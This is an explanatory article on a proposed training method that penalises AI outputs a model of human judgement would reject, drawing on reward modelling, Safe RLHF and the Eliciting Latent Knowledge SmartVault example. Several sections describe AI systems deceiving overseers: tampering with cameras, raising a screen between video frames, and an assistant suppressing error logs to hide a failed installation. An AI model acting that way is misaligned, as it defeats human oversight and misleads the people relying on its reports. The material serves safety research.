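# Penalising AI outputs that a model of human judgement would reject

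## What the penalty is and how it works

Penalising AI outputs that a model of human judgement would reject is a proposed method for training AI systems. An AI agent produces an output, such as an answer, a piece of code or a plan of action, and gets a score for it. A second model predicts how a person would judge it. If the predicted judgement is bad enough, the training process lowers the agent's score, even if the agent rated the output well. No single paper seems to have introduced the method in this form. Its parts come from work on reward design, learning from human feedback, and getting AI systems to report what they know.

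### Rewards, reward models and outer alignment

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system makes an attempt, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-reward behaviour becomes more common. Researchers call this optimisation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic scoring, points out that optimisation reinforces whatever the scoring rule rewards, whether or not the designer intended it. The system therefore learns habits from the rule's mistakes.

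Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that, if fully optimised, would produce what people actually want. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) frames it as the question of whether developers would like a model that was really trying to optimise their objective. Hubinger separates this from inner alignment, which concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the objective at all. The penalty addresses outer alignment because it changes the objective, but it does not guarantee that the trained agent will adopt that objective.

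For some tasks, the objective and the purpose match. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. But to train a car to drive "safely and comfortably", developers have to use a measurable stand-in, and the car can improve on the stand-in while its driving gets worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits such a gap. More capable agents often earn higher stand-in rewards but lower true rewards, according to research cited in the survey *AI Deception* (2025).

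When nobody can write the purpose down as a formula, developers collect human ratings or comparisons of outputs, train a reward model to reproduce them, and use that model's score as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that the learned score is only an estimate from a limited set of comparisons. Training nevertheless treats it as the goal. The paper describes earlier experiments in which the reward model's score kept rising during training, while the score from a stronger "gold-standard" model rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. The agent does improve, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it improves at raising the reward model's score, which has drifted away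 from the satisfaction of actual users.

### Two raters and one formula

Like an ordinary reward model, the penalty relies on a model that predicts human judgement. An ordinary reward model supplies the agent's goal, so more predicted approval always means more reward. The penalty can only subtract from a score that comes from somewhere else.

Write A(x) for the agent's own rating of an output x. This is the score that the agent, or the objective its developers gave it, assigns before any penalty, and zero or more means acceptable. Write H(x) for the score from the human simulator, a model that predicts how a person would judge x from what that person could see. Higher means better. The agent's final reward is

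R(x) = A(x) − λ·max(0, τ − H(x)).

The threshold τ (tau) is the predicted human score below which an output incurs a penalty. The weight λ (lambda) is how much reward the agent loses for each point H(x) falls below τ. Because of the "max", the penalty is zero once H(x) reaches τ, and raising H(x) further earns no extra reward.

Suppose that τ is 0 and λ is 2. If an output has A(x) = 7 and H(x) = −2, then H(x) is two points below τ, the penalty is 4, and R(x) is 3. The output still counts as acceptable, even though the human simulator scored it below the threshold. In general, the penalty makes an acceptable output unacceptable only when λ·(τ − H(x)) is larger than A(x), which in this example would require λ to exceed 3.5.

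A penalty is weaker than a ban, because an agent can still take a penalised action if it gains enough from doing so. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises this problem for negative rewards in general. Larger rewards later can make up for them, so blocking an action can work better than discouraging it. Raising λ makes the penalty more like a block. But according to the same paper, blocking requires people to understand beforehand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes.

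Dropping A(x) altogether would be the opposite mistake, because the best possible reward would then be zero and any bland output that nobody minds would earn it. Experiments in *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties for agents that carry out tasks, support this. Agents trained on a penalty with no reward for finishing the task had zero task success in every run. Those penalties were for actions that a program can check, such as executing a destructive command, rather than for predicted human disapproval. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a penalty closer to the one described here, in which a judge model checks each response against a list of known bad behaviours. Its instructions require entries that do not overlap, since two entries for one flaw would punish it twice, in effect doubling λ for that flaw alone.

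Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, mention another way to combine two scores, which is to take the minimum of a system's task score and an evaluator's score for its answers. The formula above gives the same result if λ is 1 and A(x) replaces the threshold τ. The agent then loses exactly the amount by which the simulated person rates the output lower than the agent does. This version assumes that both raters use the same scale. A fixed τ doesn't require that assumption, but someone still has to choose τ and λ.

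### The vault and the camera

The term "human simulator" comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for the owner to work by hand against a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. A learned predictor uses the camera feed to predict what the camera will show if the AI carries out a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the outcome looks good in the predicted pictures. Developers train a model to predict those judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted pictures score well.

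People can follow only the simplest action sequences step by step, and have to judge complicated ones by the camera's pictures. A complicated sequence might have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera, and the pictures would look just as good. The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is in an unstable position.

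The predictor must still represent the tampering, however, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it only on episodes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly.

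One reporter is the direct translator, which reports what is true according to the AI's own world model, whether or not a person could have noticed it. The predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator converts the predictor's description into human terms and answers from the result. The other reporter is the human simulator, which takes only the video and the sequence of actions from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from seeing them.

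The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest for solutions, compares the human simulator and the direct translator on a pair of worlds with identical camera pictures. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "Yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "Yes" in the first and "No" in the second. In a second example, a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the untouched room. The first screen takes a second to go up, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth attempt the screen rises in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine attempts, then abruptly reports a safe diamond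 on the tenth. The direct translator's answer barely changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth.

If the people who label the episodes never err, the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well. If they do err, Christiano and colleagues note, training favours the human simulator because it copies the errors too. Friedl and colleagues have since proved formal versions of both points. They call the simulator an "evaluation simulator" because the judge need not be a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model could learn, every sufficiently capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is flawless in training but errs in some situation outside it, a training method that doesn't favour any capable agent over another may still produce one. Both theorems assume idealised agents that behave optimally under any change in their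 environment, so they show what training can lead to but not how often.

Christiano and colleagues consider the human simulator a failure because they want a reporter whose "Yes" they can trust, and a simulator's "Yes" means only that a person would have been satisfied. The penalty deliberately uses the same kind of model to find objections. A human simulator is easier to train than a direct translator because human labels are the right data for it. The penalty also relies on the simulator only for its objections. A low H(x) reduces the agent's reward, while a high H(x) leaves A(x) unchanged, because a person who sees only a faked picture would have nothing to object to.

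Christiano and colleagues recommend a similarly one-sided rule as a practical stopgap, in which many different reporters are trained and an action is treated as problematic if any of them reports tampering. But they hope a reporter will raise an alarm that a person would not have raised, whereas a human simulator produces only the objections that a person would.

### The four combinations of verdicts

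For short, the agent "approves" of a plan when A(x) is at least 0, and the human simulator "approves" when H(x) is at least τ. Otherwise they "object". The SmartVault can illustrate all four combinations with one change. In the original, the search already runs on predicted human judgements. Suppose instead that the agent's own rating depends only on whether the last frame of the predicted video shows a diamond on the pedestal, and is higher when it does, while the human simulator predicts the verdict of a person who watches the whole video. The scores below are invented for illustration, again with τ = 0 and λ = 2.

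| Verdicts | Plan | A(x) | H(x) | Penalty | R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | Bolt the outer doors as a thief approaches | 6 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Both object | Open the vault and let the thief carry the diamond out on camera | −8 | −9 | 18 | −26 |
| Only the agent approves | Slide a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, in plain view, while the thief takes the real one | 7 | −6 | 12 | −5 |
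| Only the human simulator approves | Lock up and switch off the lights for the night | −3 | 4 | 0 | −3 |

The penalty changes the verdict only in the row with the photograph. A plan can pass without the penalty and fail with it only if the agent approves the plan and the human simulator rejects it. When the human simulator approves, the penalty is zero and R(x) equals A(x), so the agent's verdict stands. This is the case for the bolted doors and for the darkened room, which the agent marks down because its last frame is black. When both reject a plan, the penalty lowers a score that was already negative. This can change the order of the rejected plans, but it doesn't change what an agent does if it can always do nothing and score zero.

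The photograph is the sort of plan the penalty is meant to stop. The last frame misleads the agent, but anybody watching the video would see the trick. Now suppose the SmartVault instead drops the diamond through a hatch into a steel safe while the thief is in the room, and raises it again afterwards. The last frame shows a diamond, so A(x) is 7. A person who doesn't know about the hatch sees the diamond vanish and something that looks like it come up through the floor, and suspects a swap. If H(x) is −6, then R(x) is −5, exactly as for the photograph. Because A(x) and H(x) are the same for both plans, the formula can't distinguish the theft from the rescue. The penalty's usefulness therefore depends on how many plans of each kind there are among those that only the agent approves.

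### Missed harms and false alarms

A harmful output that escapes the penalty is a missed harm. A harmless output that incurs it is a false alarm. The diamond in the safe is a false alarm, and the screen that goes up between two frames is a missed harm, because the last frame looks right to the agent, the video looks right to the simulated person, and the plan keeps its full reward. As rates, the two errors are

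missed-harm rate = P(H(x) ≥ τ, given that x is harmful),

false-alarm rate = P(H(x) < τ, given that x is harmless).

As τ rises, the first rate falls or stays the same, and the second rises or stays the same. A conservative predictor, built to approve only when it has strong grounds, makes a similar trade-off within H(x) itself, so its errors are mostly false alarms.

Neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate determines which plans the agent carries out. A false alarm has no effect if the agent would have rejected the plan anyway, and a missed harm does no damage if the agent's own rating of the plan is negative. A harmful plan can also be penalised and still go ahead because λ is too small, which is a fault in the weight rather than in the human simulator.

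Both definitions also presuppose a standard for what is harmful, which in practice means someone's labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for language models, reports that a notable share of the classifier's apparent false alarms were prompts that were labelled safe in the benchmark but could defensibly be flagged.

The literature mostly uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", which are easy to misread because authors disagree about what counts as positive. Gupta and Joshi count an approval as a positive, so a false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *conservative concept* likewise uses "positive" for an instance of the thing wanted, such as a burrito that is safe to eat. In *GLiGuard* a positive is a detection, so a false positive is a safe prompt that the classifier flags as unsafe.

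| Error | Gupta and Joshi | *GLiGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm (bad output gets through) | False positive | False negative |
| False alarm (good output gets stopped) | False negative | False positive |

A reader who mixes up the two conventions will read results backwards. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a language model checking answers to mathematics problems produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. The model accepted about a third of the wrong answers, but by *GLiGuard*'s definition the same figures would describe a checker that is too strict.

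## The case for letting a simulated human overrule the agent

A penalty based on predicted human objections will sometimes apply to good plans, such as the one that lowers the diamond into a safe. The main argument for accepting that loss is that failing to penalise a bad plan can be much worse. Most of the researchers who made the supporting arguments were writing about related proposals, so their arguments support some versions of this penalty better than others.

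### Unequal stakes

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Years of good driving wouldn't make up for that, so he gives each attempt at a task an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 and asks separately whether the record of the attempt is catastrophic. He judges a learning method by the probability that it causes a catastrophe and by the total reward it earns if it doesn't.

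The usual goal in reinforcement learning is to earn as much reward as the best policy in some class, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Christiano aims only to match the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. He is willing to accept less reward if the policies that earn the most also occasionally take a terrible risk.

A little algebra shows how much doubt should be enough to reject a plan. Suppose that a plan gains G if it is harmless and loses L if it is harmful, and that rejecting it costs nothing. If p is the probability of harm, rejecting the plan is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which means

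p > G/(G + L).

If G is 1 and L is 999, the agent should reject any plan with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. The human simulator's objections can then be worth heeding even if most of them are wrong, provided that the plans it objects to exceed that level of risk. Christiano's definition is stricter, because it allows no amount of ordinary reward to offset a catastrophe.

The researcher Daniel Ziegler made a similar point about very capable systems in the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022). He thought such a system could probably cause irrecoverable catastrophes in a few actions if that were its goal, and that the most careful checks, such as consulting many people, would cost too much to use all the time after deployment. Developers therefore probably need to train systems that are right every time, or very nearly. A learned model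 of human judgement helps because it can score far more outputs during training than people could.

Christiano also describes how to train for his target. During training, a judge, which he calls the oracle, can examine any record and decide whether it is catastrophic, even if the situation never arose. Before each real attempt, the procedure searches all possible environments for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe. It adds the record of any catastrophe it finds to the training data with a reward of −1, which is lower than any ordinary reward, and then searches again. Christiano notes that this process must end if the agent learns competently, but the search takes exponentially long. A faster version trains a second agent to act as the environment and rewards it for provoking catastrophes. He doesn't think this version can work on its own.

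The −1 works much like the penalty, since the judge's objection outweighs whatever else the agent achieved. But Christiano accepts a human judge only for weak AI systems. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a person, so he wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. His argument supports giving objections special weight, but it gives much less support to relying on a model of an unaided person to raise them.

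*Online learning 3: adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* explains the problem with putting catastrophes into A(x) as enormous negative scores. Researchers measure a learning method by its regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of what the best available choices would have earned. For standard methods, regret often grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible scores, so one score of minus a million can make the method's guarantee useless. This is a reason to judge catastrophes separately from ordinary quality, and to be wary of making λ enormous, which brings the same extreme scores back.

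The stakes are more unequal in some tasks than in others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares choosing music for a user, which offers few chances to do damage, with cleaning a room, which offers more. Its examples of outcomes to avoid altogether include a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients and an assistant writing an unacceptable email. In such cases the agent has to learn that an action is unacceptable without trying it. A human simulator could help by rejecting predicted outcomes, if the simulator is accurate about situations the agent has never visited.

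A model of human judgement may not need to be very accurate to reject the worst outcomes. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, an essay on AI systems that follow their users' short-term preferences, Christiano observes that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of an agent killing its user. A model that is poor at ranking two good essays might still recognise an obvious disaster. This is one advantage of using H(x) only for objections, since a reward model that supplies the agent's whole goal also has to get the fine distinctions right.

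### Two raters with different blind spots

For a fixed set of plans, adding the human simulator can't let through any harm that the agent alone would have stopped. If the penalty weight λ is large enough for any objection from the simulator to block a plan, the number of further harms the simulator stops depends on how often it and the agent miss the same harm.

*Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives a reason to expect different mistakes, building on a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. Suppose an agent rates plans by forecasting the score a person will give after seeing the results. A plan to brainwash that person gets a high rating, because the brainwashed person will give a high score. If the person instead judges the plan before it is carried out, they see that it begins with brainwashing them, and they object.

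According to the post, an AI system would probably need billions or trillions of these present-day judgements, and would describe its plans in terms that people can't read. People couldn't make all these judgements themselves, so the agent needs a human simulator, which is a learned substitute for the person.

The post compares the arrangement to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. If Alex tricked Hugh into thinking that Alex was honest, Hugh would approve of him later. But while considering the trick, Alex imagines what Hugh would say about it now, and the imagined disapproval deters him. People sometimes behave this way even when confident that nobody will find out. The post therefore treats pride as evidence that an intelligent agent can work like this, although it offers no plan for building one.

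The learned substitute may still come to differ from the real person, and a commenter on the post points out that no feedback loop would then correct it. The substitute is also limited by what the person knows. In the post's example, an AI system designing nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A person who doesn't know what that means can't judge whether it is worth trying.

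The penalty avoids part of the second problem because the agent's own rating still supplies the goal, so the simulated person doesn't have to recognise that the idea is promising. But if people tend to object to what they don't understand, H(x) will fall below τ and the idea will be penalised. Whether the penalty is worth having then depends on whether people's doubts reflect flaws in an idea or only their failure to understand it.

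### Doubt as a sign of trouble

The argument from unequal stakes can justify rejecting doubtful plans even if most of them are good. Christiano and colleagues give a reason to think that, on the most important questions, good outcomes are rarely doubtful. It appears in their report on the SmartVault, in an appendix about what they call narrow elicitation. Narrow elicitation means getting truthful answers only to questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be clear to someone who knew what was going on.

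Christiano and colleagues think this limited ability may well be enough to deploy powerful AI systems safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Christiano and colleagues argue that people are clearly safe in a world that is going well, and that something has already gone wrong by the time it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy and happy.

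Christiano and colleagues' examples of things going wrong include a camera pointed at a moving picture of a person, actors trained to look happy, and people whose neurons tiny computers partly control. All of these can look normal, but only because somebody worked to make them look that way, whereas an ordinary person going about their day looks normal without that effort. They therefore want to know why a scene looks normal as well as whether it does.

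Christiano and colleagues also consider an AI system that has to put a strawberry on a plate. If the system assembles the strawberry from scratch, it is unclear which arrangements of atoms should count as a real one. In their view, the system doesn't need to settle that, because a person could instead ask for a strawberry picked from a strawberry plant, which grew from the seed of another strawberry plant, and so on back to a time before the system did anything unusual. The person loses little by rejecting the doubtful strawberry, since one that is clearly real is available.

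This supports treating unclear outcomes as bad. If good outcomes are usually clear, a rule that rejects unclear outcomes rejects few good ones, and a lack of clarity is some evidence of a problem. This is a reason to set τ high enough that a person who can't tell whether anyone is safe counts as objecting.

However, an outcome can be clear to someone who understands it and unclear to the person that H(x) simulates. For example, someone who only watches the video doesn't know that the diamond is safe, though anyone who knows about the hatch in the SmartVault's floor does. The appendix concerns doubts that a well-informed person would still have, and it offers no reason to think that good plans rarely puzzle an uninformed one. It is therefore a better argument for a cautious direct translator than for a cautious human simulator.

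Christiano and colleagues explain in the appendix which of a reporter's answers could be unreliable without much harm. They don't propose the penalty, and applying the same reasoning to a simulated person's objections extends their argument.

### Four ways to apply an objection

An objection can change what the agent does in several ways, which differ most when the agent places a high value on a flagged plan, meaning one with H(x) below τ. Suppose τ is 0 and the agent has two plans. The flagged plan has A(x) = 50 and H(x) = −2, so its shortfall is 2. The unflagged plan has A(x) = 25 and H(x) = 30.

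With λ = 10, the flagged plan loses 20 and still scores 30. The unflagged plan loses nothing and scores 25, so the agent chooses the plan that the simulated person rejected. To reverse the choice, λ would have to exceed 12.5, or 37.5 if the flagged plan had A(x) = 100. A fixed λ can rule out every flagged plan only if A(x) has an upper limit and the size of a shortfall has a lower limit.

| Rule | Flagged plan (A = 50, H = −2) | Unflagged plan (A = 25, H = 30) | Agent's choice |
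|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 10 points per point of shortfall | 30 | 25 | Flagged plan |
| Take the lower of the two ratings | −2 | 25 | Unflagged plan |
| Limit average harm | 50, within the limit | 25 | Flagged plan up to 15 times in 16 |
| Block flagged outputs | Unavailable | 25 | Unflagged plan |

Using the lower of the two ratings as the score stops the agent from outweighing an objection, because raising A(x) has no effect once it exceeds H(x). But the rule needs a shared scale, and it also affects plans that nobody objects to. A plan with A(x) = 50 and H(x) = 5 would score only 5 and lose to the unflagged plan in the table. The agent therefore has a reason to keep raising H(x) until it matches A(x), whereas under subtraction it has no reason to raise H(x) past τ. This gives the agent more reason to exploit any errors in the human simulator.

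*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) limits the average harm of a language model's answers. It trains two models on separate human judgements of those answers. The reward model scores helpfulness, and the cost model scores harm, giving positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. Labellers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model therefore closely resembles H(x) with its sign reversed.

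Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead. Their method turns the limit into a penalty weighted by λ, which rises during training while the average cost is too high and falls once the average is within the limit. This is meant to stop either helpfulness or safety from dominating, as might happen with a fixed λ. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) also warns against fixing λ and treating the constraint as an ordinary term in the reward, a mistake known as the scalarization fallacy.

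An average, though, lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined score of a Safe RLHF answer as r − λ(c − d), where r is helpfulness, c is cost and d is the limit, so an answer with a cost below d earns a bonus. The "max" in the penalty formula prevents this.

The two plans in the table show how large the effect can be. If the cost of a plan is −H(x) and the limit on average cost is zero, an agent facing this choice repeatedly could pick the flagged plan 15 times out of 16 and stay within the limit. Carrying out the flagged plan 15 times costs 30 in total, and carrying out the unflagged plan once costs −30, so the average is zero.

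Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A model can meet the limit on average while some of its answers remain unsafe and others are more restrictive than necessary. Their method applies the limit to each prompt separately and penalises every violation, which brings it closer to the one-sided penalty.

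Other researchers have tried to strengthen the limit itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and develops a version that gives a probabilistic one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates an answer.

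An average limit makes sense for harms that add up gradually, such as mildly offensive replies. It doesn't suit Christiano's argument about catastrophes, because a thousand harmless answers don't make up for one disaster. For catastrophes, the choice is mainly between taking the lower rating and blocking the output.

### Learned side-constraints

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* recommends learning side-constraints alongside the reward. A side-constraint forbids the agent from taking certain actions, however much reward they would earn. Developers could train a model to recognise forbidden actions, with the same methods as for a reward model, and then use it to block individual actions or to restrict how training changes the agent's policy.

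The paper prefers blocks to large negative rewards because an agent can outweigh a penalty with other rewards, as the two plans illustrate. The paper adds that errors in the agent's model of the world could make this worse. Suppose the flagged plan is really worth 20 but the agent rates it at 50. With the correct rating, the penalty of 20 would reduce the plan's score to zero, and the agent would choose the unflagged plan. With the mistaken rating, the flagged plan still scores 30, and the agent chooses it. The more the agent overrates a plan, the less likely a penalty is to stop it. A block doesn't depend on A(x), so the same error can't defeat it.

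Blocking is more demanding for the people who supply the judgements. One attraction of reward modelling is that people only have to evaluate results. They can see that a game of Go ended in a win without knowing which moves won it, and the training algorithm works that out. Side-constraints lose this advantage because people also have to understand the actions, and the paper calls this extra burden the technique's main downside. In some domains, people might need help from other AI agents trained on simpler tasks.

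A human simulator inherits this difficulty, so blocking stops the agent from outbidding an objection but can't produce one that nobody would have made.

Blocking and penalising can also work together. In the slides *Safe RL + Human Intervention*, Evans describes a system in which a human overseer watches a reinforcement learning agent for catastrophic actions. When the agent proposes one, the overseer replaces both the action and the reward. The agent receives the substitute reward for the action it proposed, so it can learn not to propose it again. Researchers have also trained models to do the blocking in the overseer's place.

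A block has the disadvantage of making every false alarm final. Subtracting a penalty instead lets a good plan that puzzles the simulated person go ahead if its value is high enough, which is sensible when the possible harm is small. When the possible harm is catastrophic, the argument from unequal stakes supports a block, because it implies that large gains can't justify a terrible risk.

### When the human simulator objects to every plan

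An agent needs a fallback for when it rejects every plan. In the formula, the simplest fallback is to do nothing and score zero, so the agent acts only if some plan has a positive R(x). Under a block, developers have to choose a default in advance, such as refusing a request or switching off.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* notes that a language model can satisfy a safety constraint simply by refusing anything potentially unsafe, as long as its usefulness can be ignored. But Dai and colleagues count such a model as a failure, because they want one that is helpful and willing to respond as well as safe. An unnecessary refusal does some harm, though usually not much. An unsure agent can also hand the decision to a person, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* recommends when the reward model is very uncertain.

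An agent doesn't always have time for human review, and Christiano's model in *Learning with catastrophes* rules out waiting for an analyst to check each real action. The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on the essay calls this assumption somewhat strong. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environments will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does. The commenter suggests either limiting what the environment can do or judging the agent's actions as well as their results. Christiano's informal definition already leans towards judging actions, since a record counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision.

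Inaction is harmful when something bad will happen unless the agent prevents it. Suppose a thief is inside the SmartVault and the only useful plan is to drop the diamond into the safe. With λ = 2, that plan scores −5, as before. If doing nothing automatically scores zero, the agent does nothing and the thief takes the diamond. Rating inaction like any other plan fixes this. Letting the thief walk out with the diamond on camera has A(x) = −8 and H(x) = −9, so it scores −26, and dropping the diamond into the safe becomes the better choice. However, the photograph trick also scores −5, so the agent will act but may not pick the right plan.

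The same correction applies to the break-even probability. If doing nothing loses D, rejecting a plan is better on average only when

p > (G + D)/(G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 999, the agent should reject plans with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm if inaction loses nothing. If inaction would lose 499, it should reject only plans that are more likely than not to cause harm. If inaction would lose as much as the plan could at worst, the agent has no reason to reject the plan.

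## The case that a simulated human fails where it is most needed

A penalty or a block works only if the human simulator predicts an objection. A learned simulator will sometimes miss an objection that a real person would make. But even if H(x) always matched the person's verdict, the penalty could fail, because the simulator would copy the person's mistakes. The main argument that this matters comes from Christiano and colleagues' report on the SmartVault.

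### How a search finds undetectable harm

The SmartVault's owner judges complicated plans by the video, so if the owner would approve a harmless plan, a perfect simulator of the owner would also approve a theft that looks the same on video. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the simulator already predicts the owner's judgement correctly.

The AI searches through many plans for the ones that score best. Christiano and colleagues point out that relying on a human simulator therefore gives the SmartVault an incentive to tamper with its sensors whenever that would fool the owner. Faked video might not matter much if the AI picked plans at random and few of them faked it.

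In their version, predicted approval is the agent's whole goal. Using the simulator only for a penalty weakens the incentive without removing it. With the scores used earlier, bolting the doors has A(x) = 6, while sliding a photograph in front of the lens and raising a screen between two frames of the video each have A(x) = 7. Without the penalty, the agent has no preference between the two tricks. The penalty cuts the photograph's score to −5 and leaves the screen's at 7, so the agent raises the screen. The owner loses the diamond with either trick, but would have seen the photograph on the video.

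Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is. In their method, one side proposes a way of training and the other looks for a coherent situation in which it would fail. Finding one is enough to reject the proposal. They set the bar this high because a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working, with little warning, soon after the systems reach human level.

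### Simulating a better-informed person

One reply is to simulate somebody who knows more than the owner. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of getting labels from a better judge. They want to train a direct translator, so they look for labels that it would get right and a human simulator would get wrong. They represent what a person or an AI system knows as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of others.

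"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a trusted person who operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A simulator of the observer would reach the same wrong conclusion, while the operator would correctly report the tampering.

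The counterexample is a reporter that reasons as a person would, but more thoroughly. It checks for all 100 vulnerabilities and so agrees with the operator, without using the AI's knowledge of the theft. It would still miss an attack that depends on something no person knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

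The next idea is to have AI assistants do research and teach people what they find, so that the operator can carry out and label more sophisticated attacks. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. They object that teaching people what an AI system knows could take far more computation than training the system, because training changes the system in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anybody could understand the result. Their example is a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation. They want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the AI, and within that limit people's understanding could fall behind the AI's. A simulator of the assisted person would then miss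 any attack that exploits the difference.

The last proposal from Christiano and colleagues, a speculative technique called imitative generalization, skips teaching people and searches directly for the change to their world model that would let them make the best predictions. With the same computing budget as the AI, the search might find an equally good model. But the best model may have no variable that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so somebody using it could predict the video accurately and still not know how to work out whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Finding ourselves in the simulation might be much easier than writing it, but the researchers can't yet describe how to do the equivalent for every possible model.

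Other researchers haven't solved this problem either. The Alignment Research Center's contest drew 197 proposals, and its account of the results gives counterexamples to the approaches behind about 90% of them. Many of these proposals tried to favour the direct translator by rewarding some feature of how it works, such as giving similar answers about similar worlds, rather than by improving the labels.

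The penalty can be useful without catching everything, so it doesn't have to meet the standard that Christiano and colleagues set. If an observer thinks of three of the 100 vulnerabilities at random, they overlook any particular one 97% of the time. A simulator that has learned from operators to check for all 100 overlooks none of them. Simulating a better-informed person could therefore catch many harms that an observer would miss, if developers can afford the labels. It would still miss the harms that people wouldn't recognise even with help, and a very capable agent is the most likely to find ways to cause those.

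### Partial observability

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical version of the problem. They study partial observability, which here means that the people judging an AI system see only part of what happens. Let s be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and G(s) its true value to the person. The person sees only an observation o(s), such as a log or a video. They then form a belief B(s′ | o(s)), which is the probability they give to each possible course of events s′. The attempt's value in the person's eyes is

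G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over every s′ that the person considers possible. The overestimation error is the amount by which the attempt looks better than it is:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback ignores the difference between s and o(s), so it trains the agent to maximise G_obs.

In the paper's example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics processors. The person judging it sees only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, and if the CUDA installation fails, the log looks as if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver.

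In one version that Lang and colleagues tested, the CUDA installation works half the time. The driver is worth 1, a working CUDA installation is worth 10, a failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6. When the log mentions only the driver, the person thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there, for a total of 1, or to have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. The person therefore values the attempt at −2, the average of the two.

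| Result | True value | Value in the person's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the assistant hides it | −5 | −2 |
| Average if the assistant shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average if the assistant hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
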